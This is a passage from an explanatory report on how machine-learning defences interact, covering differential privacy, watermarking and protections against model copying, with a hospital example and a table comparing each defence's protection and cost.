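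Duddu and colleagues explain conflicts between defences by the order in which they are applied. A later defence conflicts with an earlier one if it removes a weakness that the earlier one relies on, or overwrites the earlier one's changes. DP-SGD reduces memorisation, so it weakens watermarks that the model has to memorise, but it can't remove a watermark that the owner adds to the answers afterwards. This rule correctly predicted the outcome for 27 of 30 previously untested combinations. A simpler rule, based only on whether the defences are applied at different stages, was right for 18.

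For the hospital, this makes separate layers more practical than one layer of noise. The hospital can train the model with DP to protect the patients, then alter or limit the model's answers to hinder copying. If the second layer doesn't use the patients' records again, it is post-processing and uses none of the privacy budget. Proof of work doesn't meet this condition because its teachers train on the records.

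There is less evidence on how private training itself affects copying. *SoK* (Duddu, Szyller and Asokan, 2023), a survey of how defences affect other risks, lists this interaction as unexplored, although Liu and colleagues had run a small test in 2021. *Amulet* (2025), which presents a software library for testing such interactions, notes that no one has yet comprehensively evaluated the factors behind them.

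The main defences compare as follows:

| Defence | What it protects | From whom | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private training | Individual training records, including in any copy | Anyone, even with the weights and unlimited queries | A less accurate model, and weaker watermarks in the training data |
| Private prediction | Individual training records | Anyone who sees only the answers | A limited number of answers, with more noise if the limit is higher |
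| Random noise sized to the margin | The function, temporarily | Attackers with too few queries to average out the noise | Wrong answers for honest customers |
| Designed perturbation | The function, temporarily | Attackers who train on the answers as received | Distorted answers, with no guarantee for the records |
| Query limits and pricing | The function, and the records if the limit enforces a DP budget | Attackers who need many queries and can't spread them over enough accounts | Refusals, delays or higher prices for heavy users |
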